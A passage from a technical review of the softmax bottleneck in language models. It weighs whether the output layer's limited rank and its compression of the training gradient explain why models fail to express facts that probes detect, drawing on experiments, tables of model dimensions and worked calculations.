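The follow-up also tested summaries with FactCC, an automatic score for whether a summary agrees with its source. The combined output layer helped the smallest model most:

| Model | CNN/Daily Mail: standard → combined | XSum: standard → combined |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Small | 46.2 → 48.1 | 25.4 → 27.3 |
| T5-Base | 47.8 → 48.7 | 24.9 → 26.0 |
| BART-Base | 47.9 → 48.3 | 24.1 → 24.2 |
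| BART-Large | 49.5 → 50.0 | 26.3 → 24.8 |

The bottleneck explanation predicts a gain that shrinks with model size, though larger models might benefit less for other reasons. The test also measures faithfulness to a text in the prompt. A question like the one about the Volvo B58 requires recall from the weights, and a pointer can't help if the answer isn't in the prompt.

The evidence from GPT-3.5, for which the paper gives a hidden size of about 12,000, is weaker. Given the jester sentence, the model assigned about 67% of the probability to "woman" and only a little to "queen". In other examples, reordering the options could change the most likely word. But an uneven split between two right words could have many causes, and a parallelogram should push probability onto "queen" and "man", which hardly happened.

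Most of these experiments used models from 2019 and 2020 that are very small by current standards, and later work has changed the explanation. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) added a pointer mechanism to new models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. It outperformed the 2023 partitions when compared at the smallest size, and predictions improved even for tokens that the models didn't copy. They attribute these gains mainly to a better training signal, which would support the training claim more than the expressivity claim.

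### Errors among unlikely tokens

The rank limit can also distort the probabilities of unlikely tokens. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) show why the common practice of discarding every token below some probability works. Suppose a model gives every token at least 90% of its true probability. The possible tokens then keep at least 90% of the total, which leaves at most 10% for impossible ones. Setting the threshold at 10% before sampling therefore removes every impossible token, but it also removes many good ones.

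To be more selective, they use the output matrix to work out where the errors could be. If the hidden state minimizes cross-entropy, the average token vectors match, as on the square:

$$W^\top \hat{p} = W^\top p^*$$

where p̂ is the model's distribution and p* the true one. These are d equations that the true distribution has to satisfy. For each token, a computer program looks for a distribution that satisfies them, stays reasonably close to the model's output, and gives that token zero probability. If there is none, the token must be a real possibility.

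The output in the third case above, on the square, is (0.36, 0.24, 0.16, 0.24). The equations require only that token 1 exceed token 3 by 0.2 and that tokens 2 and 4 be equal. The true distribution could therefore be (0.60, 0, 0.40, 0) or (0.20, 0.40, 0, 0.40), and the equations guarantee a nonzero probability only for token 1.

The same equations create a problem for the bottleneck as an explanation of the probe–generation gap. Both of those true distributions lead to the same best output, and therefore to the same hidden state, apart from directions of h that don't affect the output. No probe on h, linear or nonlinear, could tell them apart. At the training optimum, a pure failure of expressivity would therefore hurt the probe as much as the output. Real training stops short of the optimum, so h may keep traces of the difference. A probe at an earlier layer or another token position could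 also still succeed. The bottleneck explanation has to rely on one of these exceptions.

In pilot experiments on GPT-2, Finlayson and colleagues simplified the program to use only about 20 directions of W, because the full version took over a minute per token. After "Taylor", the method rejected the fragment "Sw", which had a probability of 0.22%, but kept the surname "Hanson", at 0.17%. The fragment probably scored well only because its row of W resembles that of "Swift". When the settings allowed only a few tokens, the method made generated text more similar to human text for all four sizes of GPT-2, by about two to three points on a 100-point scale. Human judges only narrowly preferred the method's text. Using more directions of W improved the scores, which is decent evidence that the output layer causes some of these errors.

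One of their examples is a factual question, "The capital of Ghana is", which follows a list of three other capitals. GPT-2 XL gave 99% probability to "Acc", the start of "Accra", followed by 0.7% to "Ab" and 0.07% to "Kum". Ordinary thresholds removed both of these alternatives, while the more elaborate method kept them. Any effect of the rank limit on this distribution was confined to the last 1% of probability.

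Finlayson and colleagues ask whether the bottleneck is a problem after all, and cite Grivas and colleagues' finding that tokens that can never be ranked first are rare. They suggest that ordinary truncation thresholds hide the damage. A later theoretical paper, *Foundations of Top-k Decoding for Language Models*, also treats truncation as a way to recover a distribution over few tokens from noisy probabilities, but its theory doesn't require the noise to come from the output layer.

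### How many competing tokens fit

A model with a hidden size in the thousands can usually set the logits of a few tokens independently. Setting five logits with a hidden size of 4,000 means solving five linear equations in 4,000 unknowns, which is always possible if the five tokens' rows in the output matrix are linearly independent. If the matrix has 100,000 random rows of length 1, the smallest hidden vector that sets all five logits to 15 gives those tokens a combined probability of about 99%, and no other token gets more than about one in a million. Basri and Jacobs reached a similar conclusion for trained matrices. Real text may not require a high-rank logit matrix either. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) reports that a low-rank matrix of logits can fit a sample of real next-token frequencies much better than trained models do.

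A toy network from 2026 shows that training can find an efficient code for such sets. The code resembles a Bloom filter, which records a set compactly in a row of bits. Each item corresponds to a few of the bits, and adding the item sets them to 1. An item counts as a member if all of its bits are 1. The filter never misses a member, but it occasionally accepts a non-member because other items have set all of its bits.

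Suppose there are 12 switches and each word owns three:

| Word | Its switches | How many are on |
|---|---|---|
| king | 1, 4, 9 | 3 |
| woman | 2, 4, 11 | 3 |
| queen | 1, 5, 11 | 2 |
| man | 2, 7, 9 | 2 |

Adding "king" and "woman" turns on switches 1, 2, 4, 9 and 11. If the hidden state records which switches are on, and each word's row of W marks that word's switches, the logit is the count in the last column. The rows of W don't form a parallelogram, and multiplying the counts by 5 makes each right word about 150 times as likely as either wrong one.

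The toy network had one hidden layer and a vocabulary much larger than its hidden size. It was trained to take a random set of tokens, mixed in random proportions, and give each the same probability. After training, its input weights fell into two clusters, which gave each token a binary code. The hidden layer converted the mixed values to nearly on or off, and the output layer scored each token by how much its code overlapped with the result. When the network failed, it was usually because every hidden unit in an extra token's code was also on, so that token received the same probability as the correct ones.

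The standard formula for Bloom filters gives about 34 switches per right answer for a vocabulary of 100,000, if the chance of any extra token is kept near 1%. A hidden size of 4,000 would then have room for nearly 120 right answers. There is no evidence that large language models use such a code, and they have to fit much else into the same dimensions. But the example shows that a narrow layer, trained in the ordinary way, can handle several answers well.

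Models may still do badly on questions with several answers, but limited width is only one possible reason. Zucchet and colleagues found that small transformers systematically leak probability to tokens outside the correct set. They also showed that storing a distribution over k tokens takes about k times as much capacity as storing a single answer, and that training on one sampled token at a time adds noise that single-answer contexts don't have. In their experiments, removing this noise and increasing the hidden size each improved predictions for ambiguous contexts and barely affected the others. Leaked probability alone therefore doesn't show that the softmax bottleneck is the cause.

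### Which factual errors this leaves

The bottleneck is a plausible cause of error when the right answers' rows add up to nearly the same vector as the rows of some wrong answers. That is probably uncommon for factual questions, because the right answers to one question are usually of the same kind. For example, "Paris" and "Berlin" are both capitals, so they are adjacent corners of the parallelogram they form with "France" and "Germany", and the geometry doesn't prevent them from being the two most probable answers. Questions to which "Paris" and "Germany", which are opposite corners, are both good answers are rarer.

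The softmax bottleneck could also matter when candidate answers are nearly tied. If three candidates should get probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%, a small distortion can reorder them, as in the last case on the square. This could explain some wrong greedy answers, but only where the model's output is spread over several candidates.

Misplaced probability in the tail instead causes occasional errors in sampled answers. If 1% of the probability at each step goes to bad tokens, a sampled answer of 20 tokens has an 18% chance of including at least one. The right token still has the highest probability at every step, so greedy decoding would avoid all of these errors, and sampling another answer would usually produce the right one.

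Gemma's answer to the Volvo question fits none of these patterns. Both right answers in the candidate list, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", begin with the same word, so a model that used the fact would only need to make one first word likely. Instead, Gemma ranked "BMW" far above "Volvo".

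## Published model sizes: hidden size against vocabulary

Every large open-weight model has far more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its hidden state. In the models below, the hidden size d is between 1% and 13% of the vocabulary size V. This ratio is a poor guide to whether a model can put nearly all the probability on one token. The last two columns are more informative. They give the overlap between a typical row of W and its nearest neighbour, and the hidden state length that guarantees one token a probability of 99%. Both are calculated as if the rows of W were random vectors of length 1.

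| Model | d | V | d/V | Largest overlap | Length for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (2019) | 1,600 | 50,257 | 3.2% | 0.116 | 17.4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 16,384 | 128,256 | 12.8% | 0.038 | 17.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B (2025) | 2,560 | 262,208 | 1.0% | 0.099 | 18.9 |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 5,120 | 202,048 | 2.5% | 0.069 | 18.1 |
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 2,880 | 201,088 | 1.4% | 0.092 | 18.5 |
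| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 7,168 | 129,280 | 5.5% | 0.057 | 17.4 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 7,168 | 163,840 | 4.4% | 0.058 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3.8, 2.4T parameters (2026) | 8,192 | 248,320 | 3.3% | 0.055 | 18.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 5,120 | 129,280 | 4.0% | 0.068 | 17.6 |
| Meta, 816B parameters (2026) | 8,192 | 202,048 | 4.1% | 0.055 | 17.8 |
| Marin, 535B parameters (2026) | 6,144 | 128,256 | 4.8% | 0.062 | 17.4 |

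DeepSeek gives its hidden sizes in two technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The other 2026 figures come from model cards by Alibaba's Qwen team, Moonshot AI's model card for *Kimi K3*, and Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. In *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (2026), Kadav, Flores and colleagues collected the sizes of the 2025 models from official configuration files. Some vocabulary sizes include a few padding rows that correspond to no token.

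OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the hidden sizes of their leading closed models. Researchers have inferred the hidden sizes of some older ones from the models' outputs. For example, *Inferring the model dimension of API-protected LLMs* suggests a hidden size of 4,608 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Hidden size has grown much more slowly than parameter count. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, almost 1,900 times as many, but Kimi K3's hidden size is only 4.5 times as large. Developers add most of the parameters elsewhere, especially in sub-networks called "experts", only a few of which process each token. Still, every model in the table has a hidden size above roughly 1,000, the level below which performance drops in experiments.

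In some recent models, d also understates how much the inner layers hold. DeepSeek's V4 and V4.1 models pass four parallel vectors of d numbers per token from layer to layer, and *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) describes four such streams in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and GLM-5.3-Flash. The output layer still takes a single vector of d numbers. A probe on all four streams would have four times as many inputs as W, and it could outperform the output by using information the model drops when it merges the streams.

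### Width and factual accuracy in three DeepSeek models

Three of DeepSeek's models have the same vocabulary size but different hidden sizes, and DeepSeek tested the base version of each on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions:

| Model | d | Parameters | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 4,096 | 284B | 30.1% |
| V4.1-Flash | 5,120 | 552B, plus 196B in lookup tables | 42.3% |
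| V4-Pro | 7,168 | 1.6T | 55.2% |

Accuracy rises with hidden size, as the expressivity claim predicts. But parameter count rises too, and a simpler explanation is that models with more parameters can store more facts. The training data also improved between V4 and V4.1. Without a probe for comparison, these scores don't show whether a model never learned a fact or learned it but failed to express it.

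### Why the ratio misleads

To give one token a probability of 99%, a model has to raise its logit far enough above the others. The hardest case is when all the other tokens are tied for second place. The lead must then be

$$\ln\big(99\,(V-1)\big)$$

which is about 16.4 for a vocabulary of 128,256. In any other case a smaller lead over the runner-up is enough.

Whether a hidden state can produce this lead depends on how much the rows of W overlap, where the overlap of two rows of length 1 is their dot product. For random rows, the overlap averages zero, has a standard deviation of 1/√d and is roughly normally distributed. The largest of V draws from a normal distribution is about √(2 ln V) standard deviations above the average, so the largest overlap with a given row is about

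$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln V}{d}}$$

Llama 3 8B, one of the three models in Gekhman and colleagues' study, has d = 4,096 and V = 128,256. The standard deviation is therefore 1/64, and the largest draw is about 4.85 standard deviations, which gives an overlap of 0.076. A hidden state of length α along the right token's row gives that token a logit of α and every other token at most 0.076α. The lead is then at least 0.924α, so a lead of 16.4 requires a length of about 18. Some tokens have closer neighbours, but even the closest of all eight billion pairs, which overlap by about 0.11, require a length of only 18.3.

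This calculation depends on V only through its logarithm. Doubling the vocabulary halves d/V but raises the largest overlap only from 0.076 to 0.078 and the length only from 17.7 to 18.5. Across the table, d/V varies by a factor of 13, while the length varies by about 11%.

For a single right answer, comparing d with 2 ln V is more informative. For most of these models, 2 ln V is about 24. If d were that small, the formula would give an overlap of about 1, and random rows would no longer separate the tokens. Every hidden size in the table is at least 70 times 2 ln V.

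On the two-dimensional circle, by contrast, 128,256 tokens would require a hidden state about 4 billion long for the same 99%.

### Similar tokens, normalization and caps

Trained rows are not random. Words with similar uses get similar rows, so the right token may have many close neighbours.

Suppose the right token belongs to a group of 21 tokens whose rows all overlap with each other by 0.9. A hidden state pointing along the right token's row would need a length of about 76 to give that token 99% probability. A length of about 28 is enough if the hidden state points mostly along the part of the row that the rest of the group doesn't share. Clustering of this kind therefore raises the required length by about half, provided that the earlier layers learn to aim the hidden state well. It makes the answer inexpressible only if the right token's row lies inside the shape formed by the other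 rows, which Grivas and colleagues found to be rare.

Overlap shared by the entire vocabulary costs nothing, because it shifts every logit in a context equally, as Kadav and colleagues note.

The normalization before the output layer also limits the hidden state's length. The usual method, RMS normalization, divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned weight. If those weights are close to 1, the result has a length of about √d, where d is the number of entries. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* uses the same arithmetic to calculate a maximum length of about 22.6 for a vector of 512 numbers inside the model's attention layers. A final hidden state of 4,096 numbers would have a length of about 64, more than twice what even the group of similar tokens requires.

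This comparison assumes rows of length 1, but how certain a model can be depends on the length of the hidden state multiplied by the length of the row. With a hidden state of length 64, rows of length 0.28 would be enough in the random case. A row of 4,096 entries that are typically 0.02 in size, a common starting value in training, already has a length of 1.28. Training can also increase the rows and the normalization weights, so normalization is unlikely to stop a model from being certain.

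Some models limit the logits directly. Gemma 2 replaces each logit ℓ with

$$30 \tanh(\ell / 30)$$

which keeps it between −30 and 30. If the other tokens' logits stay near zero, a lead of 17 then takes an original logit of about 19, so the cap makes little difference at 99%. The highest probability it allows in that situation falls short of 1 by only about two in a hundred million. Raschka lists a 501-billion-parameter model from October 2026 with the same cap of 30.

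The cap is nonlinear, like the functions that Kanai and colleagues and Ganea and colleagues proposed, so Gemma 2's capped logits can have a rank above d. The strict form of the softmax bottleneck therefore doesn't apply to the Volvo B58 example, in which Gemma 2 9B assigned "BMW" a higher probability than the correct answer.

### How real output layers behave

Rounding the weights of W tests whether trained models have the room for error that the random-row estimate predicts. Kadav and colleagues stored each weight in 4 bits, which allows only 16 levels within each small group of weights, and left the rest of the network unchanged. A circle of 128,256 tokens would not survive this rounding. With the better of two simple rounding methods, perplexity on Wikipedia text stayed within 1.1% of the original for Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B.

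For Phi-4-mini it rose from 11.65 to 30.94. Based on the ratio d/V, we would expect the opposite, since it is 1.5% for Phi and 1.0% for Qwen3.5 4B. Part of the damage came from the average row, which doesn't affect the exact predictions but affects the rounding. When Kadav and colleagues subtracted four times the average row before rounding, the distortion of Phi's predictions fell by about 73%. The effect of training on the rows evidently matters more here than the dimensions of the matrix.

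The estimate also implies that real models should be able to reach near-certainty on easy facts. In an example from Finlayson and colleagues, GPT-2 XL, the narrowest model in the table, did so for the capital of Ghana. Average confidence is much lower on ordinary text, where several next words are often reasonable and a model should usually not be certain. Kadav and colleagues measured a mean gap between the top two logits of 2.59 for Gemma 3 4B and 1.96 for Phi-4-mini, which makes the top token typically about 13 and 7 times as likely as the runner-up.

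The probe–generation gap does not typically involve low confidence. In the Volvo example, Gemma 2 9B strongly favored the wrong company.

### The rank of real logits

The rank limit is only an upper bound on the number of directions in which the logits can vary. They could vary in far fewer, either because the token vectors occupy only part of the available space or because the contexts in real text don't require more.

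The first possibility looks unlikely. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) estimates the effective dimension of the token embeddings in a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a hidden size of 1,536, using samples of 500 to 20,000 tokens. It conjectures that the estimate would approach the full 1,536 for the whole vocabulary. This is weak evidence about W because it is an extrapolation and concerns the input embeddings.

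There is better evidence for the second. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) looked beyond the next token. They joined every text in a set of openings to every text in a set of continuations and recorded the model's logits after each combination. The resulting matrix has one row for each opening and a block of columns for each continuation.

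The width of W barely restricts this matrix. Each block has a rank of at most d, but the blocks for different continuations can use different directions, so F blocks side by side can have a rank of up to F × d. With thousands of continuations, this limit is far larger than the number of openings, so all the rows could be linearly independent.

Golowich and colleagues built a matrix from up to 10,000 openings and as many continuations, keeping the 50 most likely tokens after each continuation. They computed its singular values, which measure how much each successive direction contributes to the matrix. For OLMo-7b, a 7-billion-parameter model, the i-th singular value was roughly proportional to i to the power −0.536. If singular values fall faster than i to the power −0.5, the rank needed for a given accuracy stays bounded as the matrix grows; if they fall more slowly, the required rank grows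 too. The singular values of an untrained OLMo-1b fell more slowly, with an exponent of −0.374, and the low-rank structure appeared early in training.

Mehrotra, Saberi and Velegkas, in *ReFoRM Reading Group*, show almost the same decay in Gemma, Llama and Mamba models of about a billion parameters. On Golowich and colleagues' scale, the models' exponents are 0.56 to 0.57. Mamba is not a transformer, so the pattern does not depend on that architecture.

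Golowich and colleagues used this structure to generate text. They approximated OLMo-1b's logits for a target prompt by a weighted sum of its logits for unrelated, even nonsensical, prompts, then continued the target prompt by querying the model only on those unrelated prompts. Over about 15 tokens, the resulting predictions were closer to the finished model's than were the predictions of its checkpoint from the end of the first training stage.

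These results make it less likely that the output layer's width is what restricts a model's predictions. The untrained model has the same width but lacks the structure, so the structure must come from training, probably from regularities in the text. If predicting text mostly requires a limited set of patterns, a layer with thousands of dimensions loses little by excluding the rest.

But "low rank" is relative here. The exponent for OLMo-7b is barely above one half. If the power law held exactly for a matrix of unlimited size, capturing 90% of the sum of its squared entries would take tens of trillions of directions. Golowich and colleagues also measured how well low-rank versions, up to rank 500, reproduce the model's probabilities, and found that the error falls steadily as the rank rises. But that error is averaged over many contexts, so a fact that matters in one context out of a million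 hardly affects it. An approximation could therefore lose many rare facts and still look accurate.

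## Training experiments that vary the output layer

A more direct test of the output layer is to change its rank and measure the effect on the model's predictions. A low enough rank makes a model worse, but in two experiments most of the damage was gone by a rank of about 1,000. Llama 3 8B, one of the models with a measured probe–generation gap, has a much larger hidden size of 4,096. The training claim has more support than the expressivity claim, but none of these experiments included a probe, so they provide only indirect evidence about the gap.

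### Narrow output layers on frozen hidden states

Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Why do small language models underperform?*, took several Pythia models and Llama-7B, froze every layer below the output, and trained new output layers from scratch. Each new layer was a product of two matrices,

$$W = AB, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{V \times r}, \quad B \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}$$

so its rank was at most r. The matrix B squeezes the hidden state into r numbers, and A turns those into V logits. They trained each layer on about 150 million tokens and searched for a good learning rate at each rank.

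Predictions got noticeably worse once r fell below about 1,000, regardless of model size. For Pythia-1B, Godey and colleagues also compared the loss with the error of the best rank-r approximation to the original W. The loss started to rise only when this error exceeded 60% of W's overall size. Much of the detail in W therefore contributes little to average performance.

This design builds in a gap because the hidden states were the same at every rank. A probe on them would have scored the same even as the output deteriorated at lower ranks. An output layer that is too narrow can therefore keep information in the hidden states from reaching the output. But this is an unlikely cause of the gap in large models, since raising the rank above about 1,000 brought little improvement in the same experiment.

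The result calls for caution because the frozen layers had learned their hidden states together with a full-width W. Layers trained with a narrow W might adapt to it, or might learn less. The measure was also an average over ordinary text, so it would barely change if the model lost a few rare facts.

Godey and colleagues also argue that language itself needs many dimensions. They counted how often each token follows each four-token context in three text collections and arranged the frequencies in a matrix. Approximating this matrix with 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions halved the error, but the error became negligible only after 10,000 to 15,000 dimensions.

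This is weak evidence about the output layer, because the rank limit applies to logits and the measured rank was that of the probabilities. If 50,000 contexts each have a different token as their only continuation, the probability matrix has a one in each row and zeros elsewhere, and its best rank-1,000 approximation has a relative error of 99%. Yet logits of rank two can produce probabilities arbitrarily close to these.

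### A free fit to 84,000 contexts

If rank were what limited a model's performance, a matrix with the same rank limit and no other constraint should perform about as badly as the model. Izzo tested this on the Pythia models in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*. The models' training text is public, so one can count how often each token follows any context in it. These frequencies are the distribution that would minimize the training loss.

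Izzo sampled 83,963 contexts of 1 to 64 tokens, spread across lengths and frequencies, and measured how much of its probability each model misplaced. For comparison, Izzo fitted a logit matrix of rank 2,560, the hidden size of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, directly to the observed frequencies. Each context had its own 2,560 adjustable numbers, and no network had to produce them.

The free fit came far closer to the frequencies than any Pythia model did, including the one with 12 billion parameters. So on this sample, a rank limit of 2,560 accounts for little of the models' error.

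The small sample limits what this result shows. Pythia made about 300 billion predictions during training, whereas the free fit used roughly 340 million adjustable numbers to match only 84,000 distributions. Izzo replies that the sampled contexts occur about 254 billion times in the training text. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because rank depends on the number of different contexts, not on how often each one occurs. It is still unknown whether a matrix of this rank could fit all of Pythia's contexts.

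At least half of the sampled distributions were also easy to represent at low rank, because one token nearly always came next (the median entropy was only 0.24 nats). This is less of a weakness for factual questions, since a question with one right answer needs a similarly concentrated distribution.

Part of the models' apparent error also came from reasonable predictions. If a context occurs once in the training text, the observed frequency of its continuation is 100%. The free fit scored better for reproducing that frequency, and a model that gives other continuations some probability is counted as wrong.

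A different pattern in the data looks more like a bottleneck. Among contexts that occurred at least 10,000 times, the 12-billion-parameter model did worse the more varied the continuations were, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The model had plenty of examples of these contexts, and when continuations are varied, many tokens should share the probability. But among frequent contexts with varied continuations, the model did much better when the context was longer (a correlation of −0.70). The same W serves short and long contexts, so its width does not obviously explain that difference.

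The models' failures also look different from the Volvo example, in which Gemma was confident in its wrong answer. In the worst-fitted tenth of contexts, the 12-billion-parameter model's predictions had an average entropy of 4.45 nats, about the same as spreading the probability evenly over 86 tokens.

### Eight models with different output ranks

Godey and Artzi trained whole models, so that the earlier layers learned together with a narrow output layer. Their eight models each had 6 layers, a hidden size of 4,096 and about 2 billion parameters, and differed only in the output layer. This layer was again a product of two matrices, with a rank that doubled from one model to the next, from 32 to 4,096. They trained each model on about 11 billion tokens of educational web text, with a vocabulary of 49,152.

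The model with the full rank of 4,096 needed only 700 million tokens to reach the loss that the rank-32 model reached at the end of training, which is about 16 times faster. The gains were very uneven, however:

| Output rank | Average score, six benchmarks | SciQ | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 42.0 | 52.9 | 44.2 | 406.6 |
| 128 | 46.3 | 64.4 | 50.4 | 73.2 |
| 512 | 49.2 | 69.7 | 54.6 | 43.3 |
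| 1,024 | 50.4 | 73.8 | 55.8 | 38.1 |
| 2,048 | 50.5 | 73.8 | 55.2 | 37.6 |
| 4,096 | 50.8 | 71.3 | 56.5 | 37.3 |

SciQ and ARC-Easy consist of multiple-choice science questions, and LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage. Raising the rank from 32 to 1,024 added 8.3 points to the average score, and raising it further to 4,096 added another 0.4. Godey and Artzi emphasise a 0.55-point gap in the weighted average between ranks 2,048 and 4,096. The unweighted average differs by 0.26, and the rank-4,096 model did worse on SciQ. With one model per rank, differences this small could easily be chance.

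Validation loss kept improving with each increase in rank up to 4,096. But the 16-fold figure comes from an output layer far narrower than any in use. Current large models have hidden sizes closer to the highest ranks tested, where the effect was small.

Total size is a minor confound, since the narrowest model had about 1.8 billion parameters and the widest 2.0 billion. A bigger problem is that a low-rank output layer both restricts the predictions a model can make and changes how it learns.

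### How the output layer compresses the error signal

Godey and Artzi attribute the slow learning mainly to the second effect. During training, backpropagation works out how a small change in each of the model's numbers would change the loss, starting from the logits and moving back through the layers. For a single prediction, it goes like this:

1. The model gives each token v a probability p_v, and the next token turns out to be y. The error for each logit is g_v = p_v for the wrong tokens and g_y = p_y − 1 for the right one. That makes V numbers.
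2. The output layer learns from all of them. Row v of W changes in proportion to g_v times the hidden state, with the sign reversed.
3. The hidden state has only d numbers, so the V errors have to be combined into d. The result is the sum of the rows of W, each multiplied by its error:

$$W^\top g = \sum_v g_v\, w_v$$

4. All the earlier layers learn from this combined signal alone.

Reversing the sign in step 3 gives the direction in which training pushes the hidden state:

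$$w_y - \sum_v p_v\, w_v$$

This points towards the right token's row and away from the average row, weighted by the model's current probabilities.

In the example of four tokens on a square, suppose the model gives each token a probability of 0.25 and token 1 is right. The errors are (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Tokens 2 and 4 are at opposite corners, so their contributions cancel, and the remaining errors push the hidden state straight towards token 1. This raises token 1's logit and lowers token 3's by the same amount. The part of the error signal that survives is (−0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), and the part that is lost is (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25, 0.25). The update therefore can't also lower the logits of tokens 2 and 4, but it still moves the hidden state in the right direction.

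Much more of the signal disappears in real models. Godey and Artzi found that in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 models, the lost part had 95–99% of the length of the original signal.

More of the signal survives than a loss of 95% to 99% suggests, because the lost and surviving parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the original. If the lost part is 95% as long as the original, the surviving part is 31% as long. If the lost part is 99% as long, the surviving part is 14% as long. These figures are consistent with the paper's other measurement, a cosine similarity of 0.1 to 0.3 between the original signal and the surviving part.

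The figure also depends almost entirely on d and V. If the rows of W were random, about d/V of the squared length would survive. For Llama 3 8B, d/V is 3.2%, so the surviving component would have 18% of the original length and the lost component 98.4%. In a later paper, Godey and Artzi describe real output layers as losing about as much as random matrices of the same shape.

The loss doesn't have to be this large. For Pythia-1B, fewer than 1,000 well-chosen directions would capture 70% of the signal in a batch, though capturing 99.9% could take 30,000. The rows of W evidently don't align with the most important directions.

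One of the paper's examples is the factual sentence "John Wayne was born on May 26th, 1907." When GPT-2 models learn from the last token, the compressed signal pushes hardest towards "1907", but it also pushes towards nearby years and unrelated fragments such as "metry". This could plausibly blur exact dates. However, the blurring would occur in the hidden state, so it would also affect a probe.

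### Whether the compression does harm

A large drop in the gradient's length doesn't prove that anything useful was lost, because the compressed signal is the exact gradient for the hidden state, and no other small change of the same size to the hidden state would reduce the loss faster. Godey and Artzi argue that the compression is wasteful because changing the logits directly reduced the loss far more for the same distance moved. But no network can adjust 100,000 logits separately in every context and still generalize to new text, so their comparison uses a standard that no network could meet.

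Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, separated the two effects of a narrow output layer. One set of models kept an ordinary output layer, with its usual logits and updates, but passed a lower-rank signal back to the earlier layers. Another set had a low-rank output layer, as in Godey and Artzi's experiment. The table shows how much each change raised the validation loss, averaged over five runs:

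| Model | Rank kept | Low-rank signal only | Low-rank output layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-level, d = 32 | 16 | +0.063 | +0.144 |
| Byte-level, d = 32 | 8 | +0.080 | +0.183 |
| Byte-level, d = 32 | 4 | +0.202 | +0.293 |
| Subword, d = 96 | 48 | +0.059 | +0.180 |

A weaker signal alone causes only a third to two-thirds of the total harm. If the proportions were similar at 2 billion parameters, the restricted predictions would cause a good part of the 16-fold slowdown. That assumption is very uncertain, because Murugan's largest model had 2.26 million parameters and trained on about a million tokens.

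The experiment also removes directions that normally reach the hidden state, whereas the training claim is about directions that never reach it. It therefore shows that the existing signal is useful, but not that more signal would help. Murugan tried several ways of sending the missing signal back by another route, and none beat ordinary training with a well-chosen learning rate. Godey and Artzi tried three other fixes, all of which slowed training.

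The missing part still helps train W. When Murugan removed it from the updates to W, the loss rose by 0.63, more than in any of the cases above.

Murugan also enlarged the output of the byte-level model from 256 tokens to 4,096 by adding tokens that were never correct. This did not change the loss. The test is mild because a model quickly learns to give such tokens almost no probability, and after that they contribute almost no error.

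### A language that repeats one symbol

The best candidate for a gap caused by the output layer comes from SpamLang, an artificial language in which each text is 64 copies of a single symbol. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer with a hidden size of 576 and 106 million parameters, not counting embeddings, on 41 million tokens of this language, for vocabulary sizes from 1,024 to 131,072.

Given one symbol as a prompt, the model trained on 16,384 symbols kept repeating it. The model trained on 32,768 kept switching between the right symbol and others. The model trained on 131,072 lost the symbol almost immediately, and sometimes repeated a wrong one for a few steps. In a later run with about 512,000 symbols, Godey and Artzi measured 34% accuracy for the standard model.

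This resembles the probe–generation gap. The model has the right answer in its prompt, and by the paper's Proposition A.4, two dimensions are enough to express it. The model has 576. Yet its output is wrong, and it gets worse as the vocabulary grows while the hidden size stays fixed. The task requires no remembered facts, so ordinary failures of recall don't arise.

But nobody ran a probe. Probing h would show whether the earlier layers lose the symbol or W fails to decode it. Probing the first layer would be uninformative, because the input there is the symbol's own vector and the probe would certainly succeed.

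If the probe is a linear classifier that picks one of 131,072 symbols, it has the same shape as W and could fail for the same reasons. An easier version would take a candidate symbol as input and classify whether it matches, as factual probes do with candidate answers.

It is also unclear whether gradient compression causes the failure. Godey and Artzi point out that even in the largest vocabulary each symbol occurs about 300 times. Murugan objects that those occurrences come in blocks of 64, so the model trains on only about five separate texts per symbol. To show that this matters, Murugan trained a simple model to map each symbol to another, with 128 occurrences of every symbol. The model reached 100% accuracy when those occurrences came from 128 separate texts, but 27% when they came from two texts of 64 symbols each.

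Murugan's task is harder than copying because the model has to learn an arbitrary mapping symbol by symbol, whereas a general rule of repetition would also cover rare symbols. How far the objection applies to SpamLang depends on whether the model uses the same vectors for its inputs and the rows of W. If they are separate, they start out unrelated, and the model has to learn from about five texts which row belongs to which input. If they are shared, the model only has to pass the input through. Godey and Artzi tried both versions and found little difference, which suggests that a shortage of examples doesn't fully explain the results.

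The optimizer may also play a part. With 128 texts per batch and 131,072 symbols, a given symbol comes up about once in 1,000 steps. In the other steps, its row receives only small pushes away from the current hidden states. The experiments used AdamW, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient, so small pushes can add up to large movements. This would fit the finding that models with large vocabularies were especially sensitive to high learning rates, but this explanation has not been tested.

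### Output layers designed to avoid the problem

Earlier alternatives such as the mixture of softmaxes raise the rank of the output but don't remove gradient compression. Godey and Artzi note that any function of d numbers can pass back gradients in at most d independent directions.

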